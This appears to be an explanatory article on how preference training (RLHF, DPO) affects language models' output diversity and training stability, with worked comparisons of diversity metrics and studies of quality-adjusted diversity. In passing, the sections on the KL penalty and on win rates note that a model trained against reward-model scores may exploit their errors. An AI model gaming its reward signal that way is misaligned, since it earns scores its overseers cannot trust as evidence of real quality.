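# Output diversity and training stability in language models trained on preferences

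## How models are trained on preferences

Preference optimization is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons between answers. A person or another model marks the better of two answers to the same request, and training shifts the language model towards answers like the better one. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a separate model on the comparisons and uses its scores as a reward. OpenAI set out the standard recipe with its InstructGPT model in 2022, and ChatGPT made the technique famous later that year. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in May 2023, drops the separate model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

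These methods often reduce output diversity, the variety among a model's answers, and can also make training unstable. A stable run improves without diverging or getting worse late in training, and gives similar results when someone repeats it with a different random seed or slightly different settings.

Preference optimization is now one of several training stages. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), models in recent recipes also train on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and in some recipes a single model then learns to imitate a set of specialist models. The preference stage mostly shapes style and subtler qualities that people like but struggle to specify.

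### A probability distribution over answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer *y* to a prompt *x* gives the probability of the whole answer:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

A language model defines a probability distribution over all the strings of tokens that could follow a question. To produce an answer, the software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Two answers to the same question are two draws from the same distribution, and how much they differ depends on how widely the distribution spreads.

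Temperature adjusts the probabilities used to sample the next token. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For example, if the only two possible tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged, 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and 2 flattens them to about 0.67 and 0.33. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the more likely token approaches one.

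Raising the temperature to make a model less repetitive also raises the chance of tokens that make no sense. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 10,000 times for a random character description. The character's first name was Astrid more than 10% of the time, and changing the temperature did not fix the repetition because quality fell sharply.

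### Demonstrations, then comparisons

The classic recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on prompts paired with good answers, called demonstrations, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 demonstrations. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them synthetic. A frozen copy of the resulting model usually becomes the reference model, and later stages keep the model being trained close to it.

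Demonstrations get harder to write as tasks get harder. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason for turning to comparisons, and says that people may find it easier and faster to rank two answers than to write a full one.

A reward model turns the comparisons into a score. It is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number *r*(*x*, *y*) for a prompt and an answer. The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a judge prefers answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂:

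$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma(r_1-r_2),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores mean even odds. A gap of 1 means that the higher-scoring answer wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the following loss, where *y*⁺ is the chosen answer and *y*⁻ the rejected one:

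$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\big)\big]$$

This greatly simplifies what people want. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer one answer and 40 the other, the best-fitting gap is about 0.4, whether the 40 were careless or held a different view.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

In the third step, the model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It compares each score with a running estimate of the expected score and treats an answer as good only if it scores higher than that estimate. It also clips its updates, which removes the benefit of changing a token's probability very far at once. PPO takes a lot of memory and computation. According to *The N+ Implementation Details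 of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), a training program typically has to hold three or four models in memory while also generating new answers.

The reward model is only a proxy for human judgement, and it is least reliable on text unlike its training data. A model that chases its scores without restraint will end up in exactly that territory. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference model:

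$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers drawn from the model in training. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the model in training favours answers that the reference model would rarely give. Beta (β) sets the penalty's strength, with a lower beta allowing more change. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by discouraging collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. At best, the penalty preserves variety only partly, since Kirk and colleagues trained with a beta of 0.05 and still measured a substantial loss.

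The penalised objective has an exact solution. Writing out the divergence puts both terms inside one average, that of r(x, y) − β log(π/π_ref) over the model's answers. Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here *Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective then equals β log *Z*(*x*) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The first term does not depend on the model, and the divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* maximizes the objective. Under π*, each answer's probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by *Z*(*x*).

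The exponential makes the optimal model very sensitive to beta. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their reward scores differ by 0.5, the optimal model gives the better one about 2.7 times the probability of the other at a beta of 0.5, and about 22,000 times at a beta of 0.05. Raising beta has a drawback, as Lanchantin and colleagues point out, because it keeps the model close to a reference that satisfies people's preferences less well.

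### The DPO loss

DPO starts from the same solution and runs it backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of the optimal model:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute *Z*(*x*), which is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there the *Z*(*x*) terms cancel. Putting the model in training, π_θ, in place of π* and inserting the result into the reward model's loss gives

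$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is ordinary training on a fixed set of pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. The gradient pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected one down, most strongly on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Beta has the same meaning as before. With a smaller beta, the model's probabilities have to move further from the reference model's to fit the same preference.

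The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so both probabilities can fall, provided the rejected answer's falls faster. Lambert describes this problem, called likelihood displacement, as one of DPO's core problems. DPO also usually learns from answers written by other models or by earlier versions of the same model. These two issues may explain why reinforcement learning tends to perform slightly better in controlled comparisons. Lambert nonetheless considers the choice of algorithm far less important than the starting model and the data, and recommends that most practitioners start with DPO-like methods because they are simple.

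### Best-of-N sampling and win rates

A reward model can improve answers without further training. In best-of-N sampling, the supervised model produces *N* answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Each reply therefore takes *N* times as much computation to generate. Researchers mostly use the technique as a baseline. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 answers at a temperature of 0.7 to tell whether differences between RLHF and supervised fine-tuning came from the reward model or from the kind of optimization applied to it.

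Alignment quality, or how well outputs satisfy the given preferences, can be measured by the reward model's scores, but a model trained against those scores may have learned to exploit their errors. The common alternative is a win rate, the percentage of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer or another model's answer. The judge can be a person but is more often a strong language model such as GPT-4, because human judgements are slow, expensive and noisy. Kirk and colleagues checked their GPT-4 judge against human preferences before relying on it.

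Model judges favour long answers. The effect is large on AlpacaEval, which uses a GPT-4 Turbo judge to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) changed the baseline model's prompt and compared its new answers with its normal ones. With the prompt unchanged, the win rate is 50% by construction. It fell to 22.9% when the model was told to be concise and rose to 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

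Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices, with one term for the model, one for the difference in length and one for the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. This length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same instructions. It also matched the ranking of models on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, more closely than the raw win rate did (a rank correlation of 0.98, up from 0.94). Some of the length effect remains, though. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the requested length.

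Even when corrected for length, a win rate doesn't measure variety, so a model that always gives the same good answer to a prompt can have an excellent one. The sampling settings may also hide variety. *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on variants of DPO, generated its AlpacaEval answers by sampling from only the most likely tokens, up to a tenth of the total probability, which usually leaves a single token to choose from.

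### Four common datasets

Much of the evidence on diversity and stability comes from a few datasets.

The Reddit TL;DR dataset pairs posts with short summaries that users wrote for them. The training set that Huang and colleagues used has 116,722 posts with their summaries. Human annotators also compared pairs of summaries. Huang and colleagues trained their reward models on 92,858 of these comparisons, while Kirk and colleagues report about 64,000 for theirs.

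Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset ("HH" stands for "helpful" and "harmless") contains about 170,000 dialogues between a person and an AI assistant. Each ends with two possible replies and a label showing which one the human annotator preferred.

UltraFeedback replaces human annotators with a strong language model, which rates answers from various other models. Lambert calls it the first prominent dataset of this kind, and it became a standard choice for open DPO training after the success of models such as Zephyr-Beta.

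AlpacaFarm is a framework for developing and comparing preference methods on instruction following. It includes human preferences between answers from a supervised model. AlpacaEval began as AlpacaFarm's evaluation metric and later became a public leaderboard.

### Why variety and stability matter

Variety matters most when a prompt has many good answers. Someone who asks a model for ten story ideas gets little from ten versions of one idea. Lanchantin and colleagues note that current models, asked repeatedly for a story with a given title, return remarkably similar characters and events. Methods that draw many samples and keep the best also depend on variety, because the best of 16 near-copies is hardly better than the first. Red teaming, in which a model generates attacks to expose another system's weaknesses, needs varied outputs too. So does synthetic training data, because a narrow set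 of outputs passes its biases on to the next model. On questions where people reasonably disagree, a model that gives only one answer represents only some of them.

An unstable run wastes time and money. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model family, lost at least one day to stability problems in a reinforcement learning run of about five days for their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Their DPO runs also took days, but because of problems with the computing cluster rather than the training method. Small choices in the code can also cause problems. Huang and colleagues warn against using the same token to mark the end of an answer and to fill empty space in a batch, because the software then ignores that token during training and the model never learns to stop writing.

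Training stability also affects how reliable comparisons between methods are. The random seed alone can noticeably change the final model, so a difference in diversity between single runs of two methods may be due to chance. Huang and colleagues trained every model with four seeds and reported the failures along with the successes.

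## How output diversity is measured

A diversity measure turns a set of answers into a single number. That number depends on which answers go into the set and on what the measure counts as a difference, and papers vary on both.

### One prompt or many

Kirk and colleagues separate two quantities. Per-input diversity is how much several answers to the same prompt differ from one another. Take any measure *D*, a list of *N* prompts, and *K* sampled answers to each, so that *y*ᵢⱼ is the *j*-th answer to the *i*-th prompt. The measure scores each prompt's answers separately, and per-input diversity is the average:

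$$\text{PerInput}_D(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D\big(\{y_{i1},\dots,y_{iK}\}\big)$$

Across-input diversity is how much answers to different prompts differ. It takes one answer per prompt and scores the whole collection once:

$$\text{AcrossInput}_D(\pi)=D\big(\{y_{11},y_{21},\dots,y_{N1}\}\big)$$

Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts at a temperature of 1. They averaged per-input diversity over the 500 sets of 16 answers and calculated across-input diversity from a set of 500 answers.

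A model can have either per-input or across-input diversity without the other. If it always gives the same answer to a given prompt, its per-input diversity is zero, but its answers to 500 different prompts may still vary widely. Low across-input diversity means that answers to different prompts resemble one another, perhaps because they share a tone and layout. Stasaski and Hearst (2022) note in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* that dialogue research traditionally took one reply per conversation and scored the whole test set, which measures only across-input diversity.

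### Three sets of summaries

Suppose a Reddit user writes that a roommate keeps taking their food. The user has decided to move out and wants to know how to end the lease early. Three models each write four eight-word summaries of the post.

- The reworded set: "My roommate steals my food, so I'm leaving." "Flatmate keeps eating everything I buy; moving out." "Tired of a housemate taking groceries, I'll go." "Living with a fridge thief, hence relocating soon."
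- The template set: "My roommate steals my food, and I'm…", ending in "leaving", "staying", "undecided" or "hungry".
- The paired set: "My roommate steals my food, and I'm leaving" twice, and "Any tips for breaking a lease early, please?" twice.

The reworded set words one point in four ways. The template set contains four different claims in nearly the same words, and at least two of them are false. The paired set covers two separate parts of the post but contains exact repeats. It isn't obvious which set is the most diverse, and the standard measures rank them differently.

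### Repeated words and phrases

The simplest measures count n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens. Distinct-n divides the number of different n-grams in a set by the total number:

$$\text{distinct-}n=\frac{\text{number of different }n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of }n\text{-grams}}$$

Each of the three sets has 32 words. The reworded set uses 30 different words, so its distinct-1 is 0.94. The template set uses 10 (0.31) and the paired set uses 15 (0.47). Many papers average the score over several values of *n*. Averaged or not, the score depends only on wording, so the reworded set scores highest even though it makes the same point four times.

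Distinct-n also falls as texts get longer, because a writer keeps reusing common words and runs out of new ones. The problem is older than language models: psycholinguists who applied the same ratio to children's speech found that it dropped the more a child said. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, recount this history and propose a correction, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD). It divides the number of different tokens, *N*, by the number one would expect if someone drew all *C* tokens at random from a vocabulary of *V* equally likely ones:

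$$\text{EAD}=\frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

Liu and colleagues compared the original and corrected scores with human ratings of ten dialogue systems. The correction raised the rank correlation with those ratings from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset, but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on the other. On Twitter data, the corrected score still fell as text length increased.

The correction has little effect on small sets. If 100,000 tokens are drawn uniformly from the 30,522-token vocabulary that Liu and colleagues used, they should contain about 29,400 different ones, so the divisor is far smaller than the token count. But for 16 answers of 200 tokens each, the expected number is about 3,040 out of 3,200, so the correction changes the score by only 5%. It changes almost nothing for the 32 words of the example. Real text repeats common words much sooner than a uniform draw would,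 so per-input EAD probably keeps most of the length bias it is meant to remove. Liu and colleagues tested EAD on sets of 2,000 sentences.

Self-BLEU measures overlap between answers. BLEU, a score from machine translation, takes the share of a text's n-grams that also appear in some reference texts, usually for *n* from 1 to 4, and combines the shares in a geometric mean, with a penalty for texts that are too short. Self-BLEU scores each answer with the other answers as references and averages the results:

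$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\text{BLEU}\big(s,\;S\setminus\{s\}\big)$$

A high self-BLEU means low diversity. In the template set, each summary shares 7 of its 8 words, 6 of its 7 two-word phrases, 5 of its 6 three-word phrases and 4 of its 5 four-word phrases with the others. The product of these shares is one half, and self-BLEU is its fourth root, 0.84. The reworded summaries have no two-word phrase in common, so their self-BLEU is 0. In the paired set, every summary has an exact copy, so self-BLEU is 1, the maximum, just as it would be for four copies of a single summary.

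The choice of phrase length can reverse a self-BLEU ranking. In *Texygen* (2018), the benchmarking platform that introduced self-BLEU, an early text generator called TextGAN scored slightly better than another, SeqGAN, with phrases of up to two words (0.942 against 0.950), but far worse with phrases of up to five words (0.746 against 0.489). A later survey, *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), mentions reports that self-BLEU can fail to detect mode collapse, even though this is the failure it seems best suited to detect.

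### Uncertainty about the next token

Predictive entropy uses the model's probabilities instead of its finished answers. At each position *t*, the entropy of the next-token distribution is

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where *v* runs over the vocabulary and *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the answer so far. It is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Researchers usually average it over positions. The calculation needs the model's full probabilities, which companies that sell access to their models often do not provide.

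Summing these values over positions and averaging over answers gives the entropy of the model's distribution over whole answers. This entropy is limited as a measure of diversity because it treats two strings as different whether they differ in one synonym or in every word. If the models behind the reworded and template sets each give their four summaries a probability of one quarter, both distributions have an entropy of log 4, or about 0.17 per word, although all the uncertainty is at the first word in the reworded set and at the last word in the template set. The paired set, with two equally likely summaries, has an entropy of 0.09 per word.

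Averaging over positions also makes token-level entropy a poor substitute for comparing whole answers. A model that picks at random between two entirely different 100-word stories, then gives every later word a probability of 1, has an average entropy of about 0.007 nats per word. A model that always tells the same story but varies its synonyms at every word can have a much higher average entropy.

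*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports predictive entropy, self-BLEU and distinct-1 for models trained in several ways, using 100 prompts from UltraFeedback. TIS-DPO, a variant of DPO, had the lowest entropy and the highest self-BLEU, a collapse that distinct-1 alone did not fully reveal. The supervised model had high entropy and low self-BLEU but a lower distinct-1, so distinct-1 alone would have made it look like one of the less varied models.

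### Distances between embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Sentence-BERT is a widely used family of such models. The cosine of the angle between two vectors serves as their similarity, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The mean embedding distance of a set is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers:

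$$D_{\text{emb}}=1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

The similarities in this example are invented but follow a realistic pattern. If every pair in the reworded set has a similarity of 0.70, and every pair in the template set has 0.85 because those sentences share seven of their eight words, the mean distances are 0.30 and 0.15. The measure therefore rates four paraphrases as more diverse than four different claims, because replacing "leaving" with "staying" changes the embedding only slightly even though it greatly changes the meaning.

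Four answers make six pairs. If the two summaries in the paired set have no similarity, two of these pairs are identical answers, at distance 0, and the other four are at distance 1, so the mean distance is 4/6, or 0.67. This is by far the highest of the three, although half the answers are copies. Four different answers with a similarity of one third between every pair would also score 0.67.

The Vendi score can tell these two cases apart. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed the idea from ecology, where researchers express the diversity of a population as an effective number of species. They put the similarities between all *n* answers into a matrix, with ones on the diagonal, and divide it by *n*. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of the result are never negative and sum to one, like probabilities, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

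$$\text{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

The score is 1 when all answers are identical and *n* when none has any similarity to another. For the paired set,

$$\frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{has eigenvalues}\quad \tfrac12,\ \tfrac12,\ 0,\ 0,$$

so the entropy is log 2 and the Vendi score is exactly 2. Two answers, each given twice, count as two. The set with a similarity of one third between every pair scores 3.46.

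Mean distance also becomes less sensitive as variety grows. If a model picks evenly among 2, 4 or 8 unrelated answers, the mean distance averages 0.5, 0.75 or 0.875, while the Vendi score of a large sample approaches 2, 4 or 8. For Friedman and Dieng, the main attraction of an effective number is that twice the variety gives twice the score.

However, the Vendi score is only as accurate as the similarities used to compute it. With the invented values above, the reworded set scores 2.2 and the template set 1.6. Small distances between paraphrases add up, so the reworded set counts as more than two "effective" answers where a reader finds one. When a paper computes mean distance and the Vendi score from the same embeddings, their agreement is weak evidence because any error in the embeddings affects both.

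### Contradiction and entailment

Stasaski and Hearst proposed a measure based on what the answers claim. It relies on a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that takes two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The model compares every pair of answers in both directions, and the score is the sum

$$D_{\text{NLI}}=\sum_{i\neq j}s(y_i,y_j),\qquad s=\begin{cases}+1&\text{contradiction}\\0&\text{neutral}\\-1&\text{entailment}\end{cases}$$

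A variant weights each verdict by the classifier's confidence.

If the classifier classifies the answers as a person would, the reworded summaries all entail one another and score −12, the lowest possible score for four answers. In the template set, "leaving", "staying" and "undecided" contradict one another, which gives six contradictions counting both directions. "Hungry" is neutral towards the other three, so the set scores +6. The paired set has four entailments between identical answers and scores −4.

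This is the only measure that ranks the template set first, and it does so because that set contains errors. Contradictory answers to an open question may represent a real range of opinion, but when summaries in a set contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong.

| Measure | Reworded | Template | Paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 (higher = more diverse) | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Self-BLEU (lower = more diverse) | 0 | 0.84 | 1 |
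| Entropy per word (higher = more diverse) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Mean embedding distance (higher = more diverse) | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Vendi score (higher = more diverse) | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| NLI diversity (higher = more diverse) | −12 | +6 | −4 |

Such disagreements also occur between real models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found that variety in wording can rise while variety in meaning falls in the Olmo 3 family.

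### Tests against human judgement

Nobody knows the true diversity of an arbitrary set of answers. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) therefore built sets whose relative diversity they controlled. They used three tasks: ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment and continuing a three-word prompt.

In the decoding test, a language model wrote sets of ten answers at 100 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2, and a good measure should rise with the temperature. In the content test, crowd workers wrote five answers to a prompt with content as different as possible, then picked one of those answers and rephrased it five times. Both sets vary in wording, but only the first varies in content, and a good measure should distinguish the two. Each task had 200 sets, and ten other workers rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5.

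The two tests gave nearly opposite results. Distinct-n correlated with temperature more strongly than the human ratings did, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.91 depending on the task. On content, its correlations were only 0.33 to 0.57, compared with 0.59 to 0.77 for Sentence-BERT distance and 0.63 to 0.85 for the human ratings. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes a model's wording and has much less effect on its content. If so, a measure that correlates well with temperature may capture little more than differences in wording.

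Human ratings of diversity are also imperfect. In pilot experiments, people rated poor answers as less diverse, so Tevet and Berant had workers judge quality separately and told them to ignore it when rating diversity. Workers asked only about variety of form still gave higher ratings to sets of answers with more varied content.

Stasaski and Hearst later ran their NLI measure on the Reddit replies from the same data. Their rank correlations, next to those of Tevet and Berant, were:

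| Measure | Temperature | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Sentence-BERT distance | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| NLI diversity | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| NLI diversity, weighted by confidence | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| NLI diversity, neutral pairs counted as +1 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Human ratings | 0.81 | 0.63 |

On content, the confidence intervals of Sentence-BERT distance, the two better NLI versions and the human ratings overlap, so the table doesn't show which is best. Much of the NLI measure's success seems to come from recognising restatements. The number of entailments alone correlated with the human ratings of the content sets at −0.65, as strongly as the full score did, while the number of contradictions correlated at only 0.46.

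Kirk and colleagues chose EAD, Sentence-BERT distance and NLI diversity partly because they took Tevet and Berant's work to show that such measures align well with human judgement. In that work, however, distinct n-grams did well on temperature but poorly on content. The validation also used very short texts, mostly single sentences, written by people or small models. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that embedding models learn mainly from human writing, and that nobody had checked whether their distances capture differences in content between texts from modern language models. For code, they proposed a measure that needs no embeddings and counts two working programs as different if they give different outputs on the same inputs.

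In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 embedding-based measures, the broadest comparison so far. They built collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and changed one property at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, or how far apart the topics lay. They then tested whether each measure put the collections in the right order. Mean pairwise distance did reasonably well on simulated vectors, but its average correlation roughly halved on real text, where the Vendi score reached 0.77 and graph entropy, the best measure, reached 0.88. Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance. These collections are far larger than 16 answers to one prompt, so the results apply more directly to across-input diversity than to per-input diversity.

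The results also depended on the embedding model. With a small model called MiniLM, mean distance was poor at detecting both the number of topics and the evenness of the spread. With the larger Qwen3, it was reasonable at both. With E5, which is similar in size to Qwen3, it was strong on evenness but weak on the number of topics. With a model built to represent writing style, it could not detect differences of topic at all. A reported change in "semantic diversity" therefore partly reflects the choice of embedding model, and checking the result with a second one takes little extra work.

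### Length, temperature and number of samples

Answer length is the most troublesome confound, because preference optimization often makes answers longer. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compared news articles averaging 452 words with their human-written summaries, which averaged 52. On a score that adds up distinct-1 to distinct-4, the articles got 2.64 and the summaries 3.16, a gap that probably reflects length rather than more repetitive writing. Ratios of different words to total words all depended strongly on length, pairwise similarities moderately, and self-BLEU only a little.

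One remedy is to cut all texts to the length of the shortest, but then adding a system with shorter answers means recalculating the scores of all the others. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) instead compares each story with others of the same word count, using 800,000 stories by two models to calculate the score deciles for each length. A story can then rank higher only if it is more diverse than others of the same length. The method works both for measures that favour short texts, as most do, and for those that favour long ones, such as DSI, a measure for creative writing.

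Answer length may also explain why Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity between their instruction-following models. They based their conclusions on summarisation instead. They suspect that the measures, designed for outputs of about a sentence, work badly on long answers, and they note that RLHF models tend to write more. The result is therefore poor evidence that instruction-following models keep their diversity. Their NLI scores also need caution, because they gave the classifier sentences sampled from the answers, and sentences from different parts of two long answers may be unrelated.

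Temperature affects every measure based on samples, so models need to be compared at the same temperature. Kirk and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 for every model, although Olmo 3's developers recommend 1 for the base model, and also excluded the least likely tokens. Because of these differences, the two studies' absolute scores are not comparable.

The nonsense that models write at high temperatures also raises measured diversity. In Tevet and Berant's examples, a model asked to end a story about a fire wrote "It was a fire" four times out of five at a temperature of 0.25. At 1.1, its endings included "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was." Shypula and colleagues found that an untuned base model had the highest embedding distance in their programming task, but very few of its programs ran properly. Some researchers therefore count only answers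 that pass a quality threshold.

Some diversity scores change with the number of samples even when the model's behaviour stays the same. With 16 paraphrases instead of four, and still a similarity of 0.70 between every pair, the Vendi score rises from 2.2 to 3.9. Self-BLEU also tends to rise, because each answer has more references to match, while distinct-n tends to fall. Mean pairwise distance avoids this problem because its expected value doesn't depend on the number of samples. Shypula and colleagues switched to a pairwise measure for this reason, after finding that the share of unique programs depended on how many valid programs a model had produced.

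For the other measures, the usual solution is to compare sets of equal size. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes doing this for self-BLEU by scoring only a random subset of *k* texts from each collection. A single subset gives a noisy estimate, so averaging over many is better.

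## Variety among acceptable answers

A fall in measured diversity can be an improvement. A model that answers a factual question wrongly in ten different ways scores higher on most diversity measures than one that gives the right answer ten times. Shypula and colleagues give the extreme case of random tokens, which are as diverse as text can be but useless. If preference optimization mainly removes errors and nonsense, users lose nothing when diversity falls, and the number of different good answers should hold steady or rise even as the total number of different answers drops.

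### Counting only the good answers

Shypula and colleagues test this with what they call effective semantic diversity, a form of quality-adjusted diversity. It needs a rule *V* that decides whether an answer is acceptable (1) or not (0), and a rule *S* that assigns each answer a meaning. For *K* answers to one prompt, the score is

$$D_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\text{number of different meanings }S(y)\text{ among answers with }V(y)=1}{K}$$

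The divisor is the number of all answers, so every unacceptable answer lowers the score.

Suppose someone wants dinner ideas that use only rice, eggs and spinach. Before preference training, 40% of a model's answers keep to the ingredients, and they cover 40 dishes evenly. The other 60% break the rule, each in its own way. After training, 90% of the answers are acceptable, but they cover only 12 dishes. Each acceptable dish has a probability *p* of 0.01 before training and 0.075 after it, and it turns up at least once in *n* answers with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That gives these expected counts:

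| Answers sampled | Different answers, before | Different answers, after | Different acceptable dishes, before | Different acceptable dishes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 19.3 | 11.5 | 7.3 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 45.8 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 11.8 |
| 100 | 85.4 | 22.0 | 25.4 | 12.0 |

With 20 answers, the trained model has about 40% less raw variety than the original but still gives the user more dishes to choose from. With 100 answers, the original offers twice as many dishes as the trained model. So the trained model suits someone who wants a few ideas, while the original suits someone who can generate hundreds of answers and discard the bad ones. A comparison at one sample size doesn't settle which model offers more dishes.

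### Programs and stories

To study variety in programs, Shypula and colleagues rewrote 108 competition problems so that each prompt describes the input but leaves open what the program should do with it. The models wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program is valid if it runs without an error and returns something on every test input. This test is easy to pass, since a program that only counts the items in its input would be valid. Programs that return the same outputs are treated as having the same meaning.

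For stories, they took 100 prompts from the WritingPrompts dataset and had GPT-4.1 mini score both the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs, on scales from 0 to 1. A pair of stories *y* and *y′* then scores

$$d(y,y')=V(y)\,V(y')\,\big(1-\text{Sim}(y,y')\big)$$

The models were versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, including the Tülu models built on them. The table shows how preference-tuned models differed from supervised ones, in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). All eight differences are statistically significant.

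| Measure | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Validity or quality | +0.97 | +2.36 |
| Quality-adjusted diversity | +0.77 | +1.54 |
| Variety of wording | −0.83 | +1.48 |
| Variety of content, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |

In both tasks, preference-tuned models lost variety of content on the unadjusted measure and gained on the adjusted one. The narrowing is still real, because Shypula and colleagues found that, among valid programs alone, a preference-tuned model's programs generally duplicated each other's behaviour more often than those of its supervised counterpart. The preference-tuned models scored higher on the adjusted measure because they produced so many more valid programs. Karouzos and colleagues have since similarly separated the Olmo 3 family's diversity loss into removed errors and real narrowing.

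The result for programs is weaker evidence about preference training than it seems. DPO alone produced a gain of 0.39, not statistically significant. The clear gain, 2.49, came from models (all Tülu 3) with a further stage of reinforcement learning, which used tasks with checkable answers rather than preferences. For stories, DPO alone did produce a significant gain (0.96).

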